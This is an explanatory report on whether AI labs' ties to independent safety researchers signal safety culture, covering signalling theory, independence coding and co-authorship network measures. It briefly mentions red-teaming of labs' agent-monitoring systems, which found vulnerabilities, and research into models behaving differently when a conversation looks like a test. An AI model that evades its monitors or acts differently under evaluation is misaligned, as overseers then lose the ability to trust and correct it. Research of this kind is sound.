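# Measuring AI labs' ties to independent safety researchers as a sign of safety culture

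## What these ties are and what they are supposed to show

Labs, the companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, work with outside researchers on safety. They write papers together, lend and host staff, pay for outside work and hold joint workshops. Some observers treat close ties to independent safety researchers as evidence that a lab takes safety seriously. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, has an indicator called "Supporting External Safety Research", and an older scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave credit for similar things.

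### One lab and one researcher

Suppose a researcher at a small nonprofit studies whether language models behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. A lab could form ties with her in four ways. Its staff could write a paper with her. It could host her on a secondment, in which she would work at the lab for a fixed period while the nonprofit still employed her. A lab engineer could also be seconded to the nonprofit. The lab could give her a grant for her next project, or it could hold a workshop with the nonprofit.

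All four often come with model access. For the paper, she may need a version of the model without its safety filters. During the secondment, she may work with an unreleased model, and the grant may be free use of the lab's models instead of cash. Deep model access is access beyond the public product, including access to a model's internals. A tie is a recorded link between a lab and an outside researcher through a paper, a person's time, money, model access or an event. An independent safety researcher is a person or group studying AI safety that no lab employs or controls, though independence comes in degrees.

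Real ties seldom fit a single category. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), an evidence sheet behind an earlier edition of the index, Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research the access of an employee. The same sheet lists OpenAI's $10 million grant programme of 2023 alongside its credits of up to $1,000 for individual researchers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks red-teaming (attacking to find weaknesses) part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. In October 2026 it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and a Redwood employee. Both exercises fall into more than one category, because each combined a person's time with deep access and ended in a publication.

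### Safety culture, and why outsiders look for signs of it

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, but did not settle on a definition until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). *Safety Culture* defines the term as the characteristics and attitudes of an organisation and the people who work there which ensure that safety issues come first and "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

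Applied to AI labs, safety culture means the shared beliefs and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety when doing so requires sacrifices. The sacrifices matter because it is easy to favour testing when no launch depends on the result. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also locates the effect of culture in such situations, where it can make raising a risk or refusing to go on legitimate. The paper repeats sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture as something to install, like an operating system.

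Safety practice, as distinct from safety culture, is what a lab demonstrably does about risk, such as testing models, delaying releases and fixing reported faults. A lab can have one without the other. A regulator can force good practice on a lab whose staff resent it, and a small lab whose staff worry about risk may lack the money to test much.

Practice sometimes leaves records, but culture mostly does not. The IAEA group called the attitudes intangible and proposed to judge them by their tangible results. Its appendix has long lists of questions for this purpose, such as whether staff follow procedures even when a quicker method is available, whether anyone can name a promotion that depended on attitude to safety, and what an operator would do on reaching a step in a written procedure that looked like a mistake. Only someone who can enter the plant and talk to people can answer these.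 The agency's assessors do visit sites and review documents and procedures, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes, but most people who judge AI labs have no such right of entry.

That leaves them with what labs write and what former employees say, and neither is very good evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for a "strong risk culture" because the company's framework mentioned "embedding risk-aware practices" in daily work, which any company could write. The Future of Life Institute compared leaders' public messaging with company conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". As for former employees, the institute found that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that the company undermined it by actively enforcing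 a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising the company.

nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who advised looking for conflicts between what an organisation professes and what it does. Ties to independent safety researchers are attractive as evidence because they are something a lab does, and because researchers outside the lab hold part of the record.

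The nuclear literature offers some direct support for treating these ties as a sign of safety culture. The IAEA report recommends reviews by people "outside the normal chain of command", suggests calling in experts from outside the organisation, and asks whether a plant's management has considered requesting an external review. But its questions are meant to prompt self-examination rather than serve as a yes/no checklist, and it cautions that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. The report also lists "the invitation of external scrutiny" among the things that foster a good attitude, which makes scrutiny a cause of safety culture as well as a sign of it, so a lab with many new ties may only be starting to change.

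### The inference from ties to culture

Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A lab with a strong safety culture wants to learn about faults in its models and safeguards before they do harm.
2. Outsiders find faults that the lab's staff have missed.
3. So outside scrutiny is worth more to such a lab than to a lab that would rather not know.
4. So, if the costs are equal, such a lab forms more ties.
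5. So an observer who sees many ties should think a strong safety culture more likely.

Step 1 is nearly part of the definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly tells auditors to check whether a lab's culture actively seeks out hidden faults, as well as whether policies exist. Step 2 has good evidence behind it, since both exercises METR reported found new vulnerabilities.

Step 4 is the first weak step, because many ties involve no scrutiny. A lab can host a workshop, for example, without anyone examining its models. A lab's caution may also lead it to refuse an outsider, since each new person with access to an unreleased model adds a way for the model to leak. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Step 5 is weak for a different reason.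 It depends on how often labs without a strong safety culture form the same ties, and they have many reasons to do so.

### Other reasons to form a tie

Recruitment is the most obvious motive for these ties. A fellowship or mentoring scheme lets a lab watch a young researcher work for months before offering a job. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both supply many mentors to MATS, a training programme for independent research. GovAI, a research institute, runs its own fellowships, and its *Annual Report 2025* lists Google DeepMind among the places its alumni went that year. This shows that people move from outside programmes to labs, but not that labs support the programmes in order to recruit.

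Reputation is another reason for labs to form these ties. Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, points out that developers want people to trust them, and that governments and competitors also want assurance that a developer is no danger to others. A well-known outside researcher's name on a paper provides some of that assurance, whatever the lab's motives. A related reason is influence over regulation. A lab with outside testers can argue that voluntary arrangements are working and that a law is unnecessary, and the researchers it funds may be the people legislators call for advice.

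Ties can also be a source of cheap labour, since a lab may get weeks of skilled work on its own model for $1,000 of credits. A lab with more researchers will also have more co-authors, visitors and workshops simply because it is larger.

A lab's business model can produce the same record. The Future of Life Institute sheet, under deep model access, lists DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI as having made the weights of their frontier models public. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can examine and alter it.) Under mentoring and funding, the entry for all three is "None found". Public weights are very useful to safety researchers, but they are available to everyone, and a company may publish them purely to win users. Publishing them is also not a tie in the sense used here, because it doesn't link the lab to any particular researcher.

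In most labs, these motives probably coexist with real concern about safety. An observer needs to know whether recruitment, reputation or size would have produced the tie even without that concern. The record sometimes contains clues. Ties that serve recruitment should mostly involve junior people and end in job offers, and an effect of size should shrink when the observer divides the number of ties by the number of safety papers or staff.

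### Costly signals

Economists' standard way of thinking about this problem comes from Spence (1973), *Job Market Signaling*, which asks how an employer who cannot see an applicant's ability might infer it from education. In his example, weak workers produce 1 and strong workers produce 2, regardless of schooling. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs a weak worker 1 and a strong worker ½, in effort as well as money.

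A weak worker who studies ends up with 2 − *y\**, and so does not study if *y\** is above 1. A strong worker who studies ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, and so studies if *y\** is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly. If a unit instead costs both groups 1, weak workers stay out only if *y\** is above 1 and strong workers study only if it is below 1, so no threshold separates them. An expensive signal is therefore informative only if it costs the better type less.

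By this test, a large grant is a poor signal, because giving $10 million costs a serious lab and an unserious one the same amount. Letting an outsider attack the lab's monitoring for three weeks, with a public report at the end, is a better signal. A careless lab has more faults for the outsider to find, and must then either fix them or leave them unfixed and publicly known. This signal is weaker if the lab chooses which systems the outsider may attack or edits the report. Other ties may also become weaker signals as technology changes. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* observes that generative AI makes the signals by which employers and investors judge people much easier to produce, and the same could happen to co-authored papers.

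Spence wrote about applicants who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Labs are few and come back with a new model every few months, so a broken promise can hurt them later. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, deals with that kind of cost in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price on backing down, and describes four mechanisms. Carried over to ties, they look like this:

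- Tying hands: a lab promises publicly to let outsiders test every major model before release, and will look bad if it skips one.
- Sunk costs: a lab pays the whole of a grant at the start.
- Installment costs: a lab agrees to an outside review of each new risk report, and bears the cost again every time.
- Reducible costs: a lab pays for joint work on understanding how models function, and recovers some of the money if the results improve its products.

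A tie is stronger evidence that a lab is serious about safety when serious labs are much more likely than unserious ones to form it. Suppose there are 200 labs, half of them serious, so an observer starts with even odds. If 90 serious labs and 60 unserious ones form a common tie, 60% of the labs with that tie are serious. If 50 serious labs and only 10 unserious ones form a more demanding tie, the share is 83%. Among labs without the tie, 20% are serious in the first case and about 36% in the second.

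| | Serious labs with the tie | Unserious labs with the tie | Chance a lab with the tie is serious | Chance a lab without it is serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common tie | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Demanding tie | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |

The rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. With these rates, having the common tie is only weak evidence of a good safety culture, but lacking it is strong evidence against one. The demanding tie is strong evidence for a good safety culture when a lab has it, but only weak evidence against one when a lab lacks it.

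It also matters whether ties are separate pieces of evidence. The common tie multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, so three unrelated ties of that strength would raise the probability to 77%. But if the researcher at the nonprofit gets a secondment that automatically leads to access and a joint paper, a database will list three ties that came from one decision by the lab, and the probability should still be 60%.

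### Three separate questions

People arguing about these ties often fail to separate whether a tie helps safety research, whether it reveals the lab's culture, and whether it compromises the outside researcher. A tie can do any one of these without the others.

Access clearly matters for research. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, warned that closed release strategies make it hard to give outsiders enough access for important safety work. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, an early list of what labs had done, put early access, fine-tuning (further training of a model) and models without filters first among the ways to help. But such help, like publishing a model's weights, may not be evidence of a lab's safety culture. A lab may also show that it is willing to be examined by letting an outsider inspect its safeguards,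 even if the inspection produces little that is useful to anyone else.

Whether the tie compromises the outsider depends on money, contracts and the hope of being invited back. Leonard Tang of Haize Labs, a company that OpenAI paid for red-teaming, told Sherwood News that the field needs testers "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". In a comment exchange under *Model access for third parties*, someone asked an outside evaluator whether they were free to discuss their level of access. The evaluator replied that they could probably share some things but did not remember the exact policy, and that they expected to be able to object in public "at some point", usually in the report on the model. This single comment shows no wrongdoing, but it does show how an outsider's silence can be hard to interpret. A lab that is not serious about safety risks little by working with an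 outsider who cannot publish bad news, so such a tie does not distinguish labs with a good safety culture from those without one.

A measure of ties is reliable if two people who apply its rules to the same records get the same value. It has predictive validity to the extent that it predicts a separately recorded outcome, in this case safety practice. A count of workshops could be perfectly reliable without predicting safety practice at all.

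A lab games a measure when it raises the measured value without changing its conduct in the way the value should reflect. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how hard any signal from an AI developer is to send without performing the action behind it, and how perverse incentives change the signal's meaning. In the example above, if unserious labs learned that observers reward the demanding tie and 40 of them formed it instead of 10, the chance that a lab with the tie is serious would fall from 83% to 56%.

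## Deciding who is independent and checking that a tie exists

All of these calculations assume that the observer knows which labs have a tie. Someone first has to show that the tie exists and that the researcher is independent of the lab, usually from documents written for other purposes.

### Six fields instead of one label

A coder, the person who turns documents into dataset entries, should fill in one row for each pairing of an outside researcher with a lab, based on how things stood on the date of the tie. Each row has six fields.

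| Field | Question for the coder |
|---|---|
| Employment | Does the lab employ the researcher, even part-time or as a second post? |
| Funding | Does the lab give the researcher or their organisation money, or anything worth money, directly or through a shared fund? |
| Equity | Does the researcher or the organisation own shares or options in the lab? |
| Governance | Does anyone from one side sit on a board or committee of the other? |
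| Commercial dependency | Would losing the lab's fees or grants seriously hurt the organisation? |
| Past and future employment | Did the researcher work for the lab in the previous two years, or have they agreed to join it? |

Each answer is yes, no or unknown, with a date, a source and, where possible, an amount. A "no" requires a document in which someone denies the link. If nobody has confirmed or denied it, the answer is "unknown", because otherwise the researchers who disclose least would look the most independent.

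Funding and commercial dependency need separate fields. A large university with a $50,000 grant from a lab receives funding but doesn't depend on it, while a four-person testing company with the lab as its only client does. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that small assessors are especially vulnerable to this kind of dependence, and proposes that labs pay into a common fund instead. The coder can measure dependency by recording the share of the organisation's yearly income that comes from the lab, in bands such as under 5%, 5–20% and over 20%. These bands and the two-year window are only conventions, and another analyst can change them if the row keeps the figures and dates. Two coders should fill in a sample of rows separately and compare the results field by field, because they will probably agree about employment but disagree about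 dependency.

Suppose the small nonprofit from the earlier example gets 30% of its income from Lab A, and its researcher has agreed to start a job at Lab B in the autumn. She owns no shares in either lab. Calling her simply "independent" or "not independent" would be misleading, because her ties differ by lab. A report on Lab A could affect her employer's budget, and a report on Lab B could affect her next job, but she has no link to Lab C. Different kinds of ties can also bias a researcher in different ways. A shareholder gains when investors think well of the lab, a contractor gains when the lab's managers are pleased, and a former employee may be loyal or may hold a grudge.

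Some conflicts don't fit any of the fields. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that disclosure and recusal (stepping aside from a decision) can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. A researcher who believes that one lab is the world's best hope may go easier on it than a paid consultant would. A coder can record public statements of such beliefs in a notes column but should not score them, since that would require guessing what the researcher believes.

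### What labs said about their testers in 2026

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked labs whether "independent" organisations had tested their latest model before release, and defined the word as having no financial or governance ties to the company. OpenAI answered yes and named eight organisations. Two are government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI also listed METR, but explained that METR had early access to the model and chose not to evaluate it, partly for lack of capacity. When asked next how independent each tester was, OpenAI gave a much narrower answer.

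| Organisations OpenAI named | Financial ties | Governance ties | Material commercial dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI, UK AISI, METR | OpenAI says none | OpenAI says none | OpenAI says none |
| Irregular, Apollo Research, SecureBio | No statement | OpenAI says none | No statement |
| Gray Swan, FAR.AI | No statement | No statement | No statement |

OpenAI's "yes" was accurate, since the two government institutes seem to fit the definition. But a coder who relied on that answer alone would have credited OpenAI with eight independent testers, when it fully vouched for only three. Strictly, "no statement" means unknown, but for Irregular, Apollo and SecureBio the omission looks deliberate, because OpenAI cleared them on governance and left them out of the other two lists. A coder should ask these three organizations whether OpenAI pays them.

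Other documents can fill some of the gaps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names both Apollo and FAR.AI, and OpenAI is one of four AI companies that paid into that fund, so their funding field for OpenAI is "yes, through a shared fund". According to the same Future of Life Institute report, OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a research fund that UK AISI created. UK AISI's entry should note this, although OpenAI's denial of financial ties is defensible because the money is for outside grantees and not for the institute's testers.

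OpenAI also gives all its outside assessors credits for using its models, as needed. It does not count these as a financial incentive, because assessors use them mainly for the evaluations. That is a fair point about incentives, since credits spent on testing make nobody richer, but the credits are still worth money and OpenAI can withhold them. It is probably best to code them as funding in kind, under a separate heading that an analyst can leave out. If they count, even METR and the government institutes may have a financial tie.

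Google DeepMind told the institute that it checks each tester's independence, including governance and commercial dependency, and that it pays testers for their time. The payments are "in no way conditional on the conclusions they reach". This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but a tester may still hope for work on the next model. Google DeepMind gave no sums and no details for individual testers, so for the three it named (Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis), funding can be recorded as a probable "yes" at best, and dependency as unknown. Anthropic and Meta also named outside testers, but the published table has no answer from either about independence.

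OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all mention Apollo in their answers. A company in that position may depend little on any one lab but heavily on labs as a group. Rows that pair it with one lab at a time would not show this, so the dependency field should also include a total for the whole industry.

### Independence rules for auditors

A coder can borrow rules proposed for formal audits of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes barring lead auditors from holding direct equity in the companies they audit and limiting what other services an auditor may sell those companies. It also calls for public registers of conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods before people who leave a lab can audit it and before people who leave an auditor can join a lab.

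AEF-1 is a less strict standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, it requires evaluators to disclose conflicts, including financial dependence. An evaluator that earned half its income from one lab could apparently meet that requirement by disclosing it. The Forum has since set stricter conditions for embedded assessments, in which outsiders get access similar to that of a lab's staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that these conditions include editorial control for the evaluator, no significant commercial ties and no pay that depends on the outcome. Google DeepMind's fees would meet the last condition. Whether they meet the one on commercial ties depends on their size, which the company has not disclosed.

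So the same tester can count as independent under one set of rules and not under another. If a dataset records the six fields instead of a single label based on one set of rules, readers can apply whichever rules they prefer.

Cooling-off periods are the most contested of these rules. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge their drawbacks in a field with few experts. Under *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a forum post that criticises evaluators for being too close to labs, a commenter defended the "revolving door" by comparing it to finance, where regulators need people who understand Wall Street. A former insider, Miles Brundage, also led the proposal for audits, *Frontier AI Auditing*. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported on the launch of his institute, AVERI. His co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo,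 which might carry out such audits. None of this makes the rules bad, and they would probably be worse without former insiders. A coder only needs to record when people left and where they went, not decide who is right about cooling-off periods.

### What affiliations miss

The easiest way to decide who is independent is to read the affiliations printed on papers. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) did this for natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from, in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*. They downloaded the papers in the field's main archive, used software to extract the authors' affiliations, and sorted the affiliations with a list of patterns such as "GmbH", "ltd" and the names of well-known companies. After exclusions, they had 58,687 papers.

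At least one author was affiliated with a company on 16,226 of the papers, or 27.65%. The share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. It also varied by venue, from 18% at workshops to 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's top conferences.

Bosten and Kleinberg count every one of these papers as having a conflict of interest, a definition they describe as literal and strict. For a study of ties, the definition is too broad because it includes 1,574 papers that have only company authors, and so no outsider whose independence could be in question. Excluding them leaves 14,652 papers, about 25% of the total, that combine company and other affiliations. The definition is also too narrow, because affiliations show only employment, so a professor with a lab grant or lab shares counts as purely academic. The papers may not disclose such ties either,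 since the association behind the archive does not require authors to declare conflicts. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a conflict statement or checkbox at submission.

They also stress that having a conflict of interest does not mean acting on it. How much such conflicts matter in AI safety is unknown. In nutrition research, one review they cite found that studies fully funded by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies with no industry funding.

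### Hard cases

An academic's second post is easy to miss. Granted AI, a grants database, has a copy of the Alignment Project's advisory board list, which gives Zico Kolter's position as professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI announced in August 2024 that he had joined its board. A coder who copied the affiliation from the list would enter "no" under governance for OpenAI, when the correct entry at that date was "yes". Checking such people by hand should be feasible, because few authors list both a university and a company. A study of 22 million articles, cited by Bosten and Kleinberg, put the share below 5% in every discipline, even among authors with several affiliations. But that count would miss cases like Kolter's, where the company role isn't listed, so the coder has to look up each researcher's current roles as well as those given on the paper.

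Fellows are hard to classify as insiders or outsiders. The Anthropic Fellows Program provides four months of funding and direct mentorship by Anthropic on safety questions. The Future of Life Institute lists it as support for external research, which is reasonable as a description of help to the field. But a fellow whose income and supervisor both come from Anthropic is not independent of it, whatever the contract calls the arrangement, and the two-year window should apply after the fellowship ends. How fellows are classified can change the results a great deal. If 40 of a lab's 100 safety papers have an outside co-author, and on 15 of those the only outsiders are the lab's own fellows, the share with an independent co-author is 40% if fellows count as independent and 25% if they don't. An analyst should publish both figures.

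Government institutes look independent as organisations, but many of their staff come from labs. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes UK AISI as having roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and tech companies, including former OpenAI and Google employees. Apart from senior leaders, they earn at most £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. Giving up that much money is some evidence that they aren't seeking the labs' favour. But some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they may not stay, and given the pay gap, their next job could matter more than their last one. The institute and its staff should have separate rows, so that an analyst can use the institute's row for an official test and the authors' rows for a paper.

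Officials may also have private interests in labs. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and early backer of Anthropic, became chair of what is now UK AISI in June 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) records what he and the department agreed. He sold his stakes in Anthropic and two other companies within the institute's scope, and his stake in Faculty, which was outside it. He sold at the June 2023 value, so he gained nothing from later events. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged to make no personal profit from them. He also remained a partner at the investment firm Plural but stepped aside from its decisions about companies within the institute's scope.

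Selling his equity in Anthropic was a sacrifice for Hogarth. The Star puts the company's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reports that it could soon reach $900 billion. The dataset records his equity as "yes" at his appointment and "no" by February 2025, the date of the register, because the register does not give the day of the sale. His venture capital firm, Plural, belongs in the notes.

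Matt Clifford's position is harder to resolve because it involves a current job. Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister on AI, chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister that Clifford had taken a "global lobbying role" at Anthropic and intended to stay at ARIA. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked what assessment the government had made beforehand, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict was too serious for recusal to solve.

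Clifford gets a "yes" for employment, and ARIA gets a "yes" for governance with Anthropic. Extending this to everyone with an ARIA grant would be excessive, since most of them may have no contact with Clifford. But an analyst can rerun the analysis without ARIA's grantees to see whether the results change.

### The Google DeepMind fund

A tie credited to a lab may not exist. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with an AI Safety Research Fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year to academics, nonprofits and independent researchers, but it links only to a third-party directory as evidence. Granted AI has removed a fund of nearly the same name from its index because it "couldn't be confirmed against an official source", though it notes that the fund may exist under a different name.

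A search for the fund on Google DeepMind's site finds *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), which announces a call for proposals worth up to $10 million, jointly with ARIA and others, on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. This is unlikely to be the same fund. The announcement is dated 11 June 2026, eight days after the institute stopped collecting evidence, and the $10 million is a combined total from several organisations. The topics also differ, since the fund in the institute's report covers subjects such as interpretability (working out how models function internally) and dangerous capabilities.

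The joint call is easy to confirm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* gives the same total and partners, and adds that single grants can reach $1 million. Granted AI lists the call too. Google is also listed among the contributors to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. So Google funds outside safety research, but the yearly fund is unconfirmed, and a dataset should record it as unconfirmed rather than nonexistent.

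The error, if it is one, affects the entry on deep model access as well as the one on funding. The institute's only evidence of such access for Google DeepMind there is that the fund's recipients "may receive access" to the company's models. Without the fund, only mentoring at MATS remains as evidence on this indicator, although Google DeepMind says elsewhere in the report that it gave outside testers a model without some safeguards. Readers can't tell whether this changed the company's grade, because the panel graded the whole domain together and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

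### What counts as proof

A tie should count as confirmed only if a document from the lab or the outside party names both and describes something that has happened. A directory, a scorecard or a news story can help find such a document but does not replace it.

| Tie | Enough | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper | The paper, plus a check of where each author worked at the time | Thanks in the acknowledgements |
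| A person's time | A statement by the host or the home organisation with the person's name and dates | A page advertising a fellowship or secondment |
| Money | The recipient's statement or accounts, or the payer's own list of recipients | A call for proposals, or a total without recipients |
| Model access | A report by the outsider, or a lab document that names the outsider, with the model and the type of access | A policy under which researchers "may" get access |
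| Event | A programme or attendance list from a host that names the outside participants | An invitation, or a logo on a web page |

The coder should also record whether the evidence comes from one side of the tie or both, and give more weight to an outsider's account than to a lab's, because the lab gains more from being known to have the tie. By this rule, the joint call is a confirmed offer, but it does not count as a tie between Google DeepMind and any researcher until the funders name the recipients. The coder should record the yearly fund as "reported" and leave it out of the totals unless Google DeepMind or a recipient confirms it.

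## Measuring co-authorship

A joint paper is the easiest tie to confirm, because it is public and lists people from both sides as authors. The simplest measure is the external share, the fraction of a lab's safety papers that have at least one independent co-author. Network measures use every author on every paper, so they can also show how close the links are and whether most of them run through one person. Both approaches require the analyst to make several choices first, and these can decide the result.

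### From papers to a network

The analyst first has to choose which safety papers to count. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), uses a very broad definition of safety research and estimates that about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 meet it. A 2026 count of safety papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences includes only 215 from 2019 to 2023. Most of the difference comes from coverage, since ETO searched hundreds of millions of articles, but the definitions differ too. ETO classes about 2% of AI research as safety research, while the 2026 count classes about 1% of the conference papers from 2019 to 2023 that way.

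The search method also affects the count. An earlier count of AI companies' safety papers relied on keyword searches of preprint titles and links from the companies' websites. A reader familiar with Google DeepMind's interpretability work found that about half of it was missing from the list. The list also included anything that a company's website called a paper, such as an Anthropic post of research updates.

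The measure should cover a short period. Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* maps co-authorship in physics, biomedicine and computer science using only five years of papers, partly because people enter and leave a field and its habits change. Labs change faster than most fields. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so a window that starts earlier would mix its ties with those its founders had at OpenAI.

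Author names are ambiguous because one person may publish under several versions of a name, and two people may share one. Newman built each network twice, once matching people by surname and first initial, which merges some different people, and once by surname and all initials, which counts some people more than once. For the biomedical database, the first method gave 1.09 million authors and the second gave 1.52 million. An analyst can report a lab's results both ways, or check the names by hand if there are only a few hundred papers. The check is worth the trouble because merging a lab employee with a professor of the same name creates a false tie.

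Affiliations are harder to classify. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, used a language model to sort about 127,000 AI preprints into academic, industry, mixed (both academic and industry) and unknown. The model was right on 87% of 100 test records, and on 93% when it was also given the authors' email domains. But 16,462 of the 44,832 papers from 2025 stayed unknown. If unknown papers count as not mixed, 17% of that year's papers were mixed. Maganur and Kejriwal inspected 50 of the unknown papers by hand and reassigned the rest in the same proportions, which raised the figure to 28%. A study of labs has the same problem with unknown affiliations. It also needs the six fields from the previous section to identify independent researchers, because "academic" does not mean "independent".

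In a co-authorship network, each author is a point, and a link joins any two authors who share a paper. A paper with *n* authors produces *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five authors and 1,225 for fifty.

### Weighting the links

Without weights, a few huge papers would dominate the network. Newman points out that a physics paper with 1,000 authors contains 499,500 pairs, many of whom have probably never met. He therefore assumes that each author divides their time equally among the others, and gives every link on a paper with *n* authors a weight of 1/(*n* − 1). Each author's links on a paper then add up to 1, however long the author list. When two people share several papers, he adds the weights. Three joint papers with four, two and three authors give a pair a total weight of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2, or 11/6.

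*What holds AI safety together?*, by social science PhD students, studies 200 safety papers and uses 1/√(*n* − 1) instead. It calls this "Newman's weighting", but Newman's formula has no square root. Adding one gives much more weight to co-authorship on papers with many authors.

| | 5 authors | 50 authors |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of one link, Newman | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Weight of one link, square root | 0.50 | 0.14 |
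| Sum of one author's links, Newman | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of one author's links, square root | 2 | 7 |
| Sum of all links on the paper, Newman | 2.5 | 25 |
| Sum of all links on the paper, square root | 5 | 175 |

With the square root, being one of 50 authors on one paper counts as much as three and a half papers with five authors each. This favours people who work in large teams, as lab staff often do. In Maganur and Kejriwal's data for 2025, papers with only industry authors averaged 7.7 authors, and papers with only academic authors averaged 4.8.

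For links between institutions, the 200-paper study uses ln(1 + *a* × *b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of authors from each side, on the assumption that a collaboration with more points of contact is stronger. This works when papers are the same size. Five authors from each side give 3.26, while nine and one give 2.30. But 49 lab authors and one outsider give 3.91, which is more than the five-and-five paper, and one author from each side gives only 0.69. Adding up Newman's weights for the pairs of authors that cross between the two institutions avoids this problem. Five and five then give 2.78, and a lone outsider gives exactly 1 whether the lab has one author on the paper or 49.

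### What the network measures mean

Betweenness measures how much a person acts as a bridge in the network. It counts how many of the shortest chains of co-authors between every two people pass through that person. If several chains between two people are equally short, each counts as a fraction. In a network of physics preprints, Newman found that on average 64% of the shortest chains leading to a scientist went through a single collaborator, and another 17% through a second. A lab's outside ties could likewise depend on one employee, so it is worth recalculating the lab's results without its best-connected person.

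An institution's eigenvector centrality is proportional to the sum of its partners' scores, with stronger links counting for more. A link to a university with many partners therefore raises a lab's score more than an equally strong link to a nonprofit with no other partners.

Newman's *Mixing patterns in networks* describes assortativity, the tendency of points in a network to link to others like themselves. The usual coefficient is (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *s* is the share of links that join two points of the same type and *c* is the share expected by chance, given how many links each type has. It is 1 if all links stay within a type, 0 if types make no difference, and negative if links within a type are rarer than expected by chance.

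The E-I index describes a single group. It is (*E* − *I*)/(*E* + *I*), where *E* is the number of links from the group to outsiders and *I* is the number of links inside it. A lab whose staff write only with each other scores −1, and one whose staff write only with outsiders scores +1.

### A lab with four papers

Suppose a lab has published four safety papers. The outsiders on papers 2 and 3 have no other connection to the lab. The outsider on paper 4 is a fellow paid and supervised by the lab, but she lists a different university as her affiliation. For simplicity, each paper that two people share counts as a separate link between them.

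| Paper | Lab authors | Outside authors | Internal links | External links | Institution link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | None | 10 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 4 | 1 from a nonprofit | 6 | 4 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 from a university | 10 | 25 | 3.26 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 fellow | 36 | 9 | 2.30 |
| Total | | | 62 | 38 | 7.17 |

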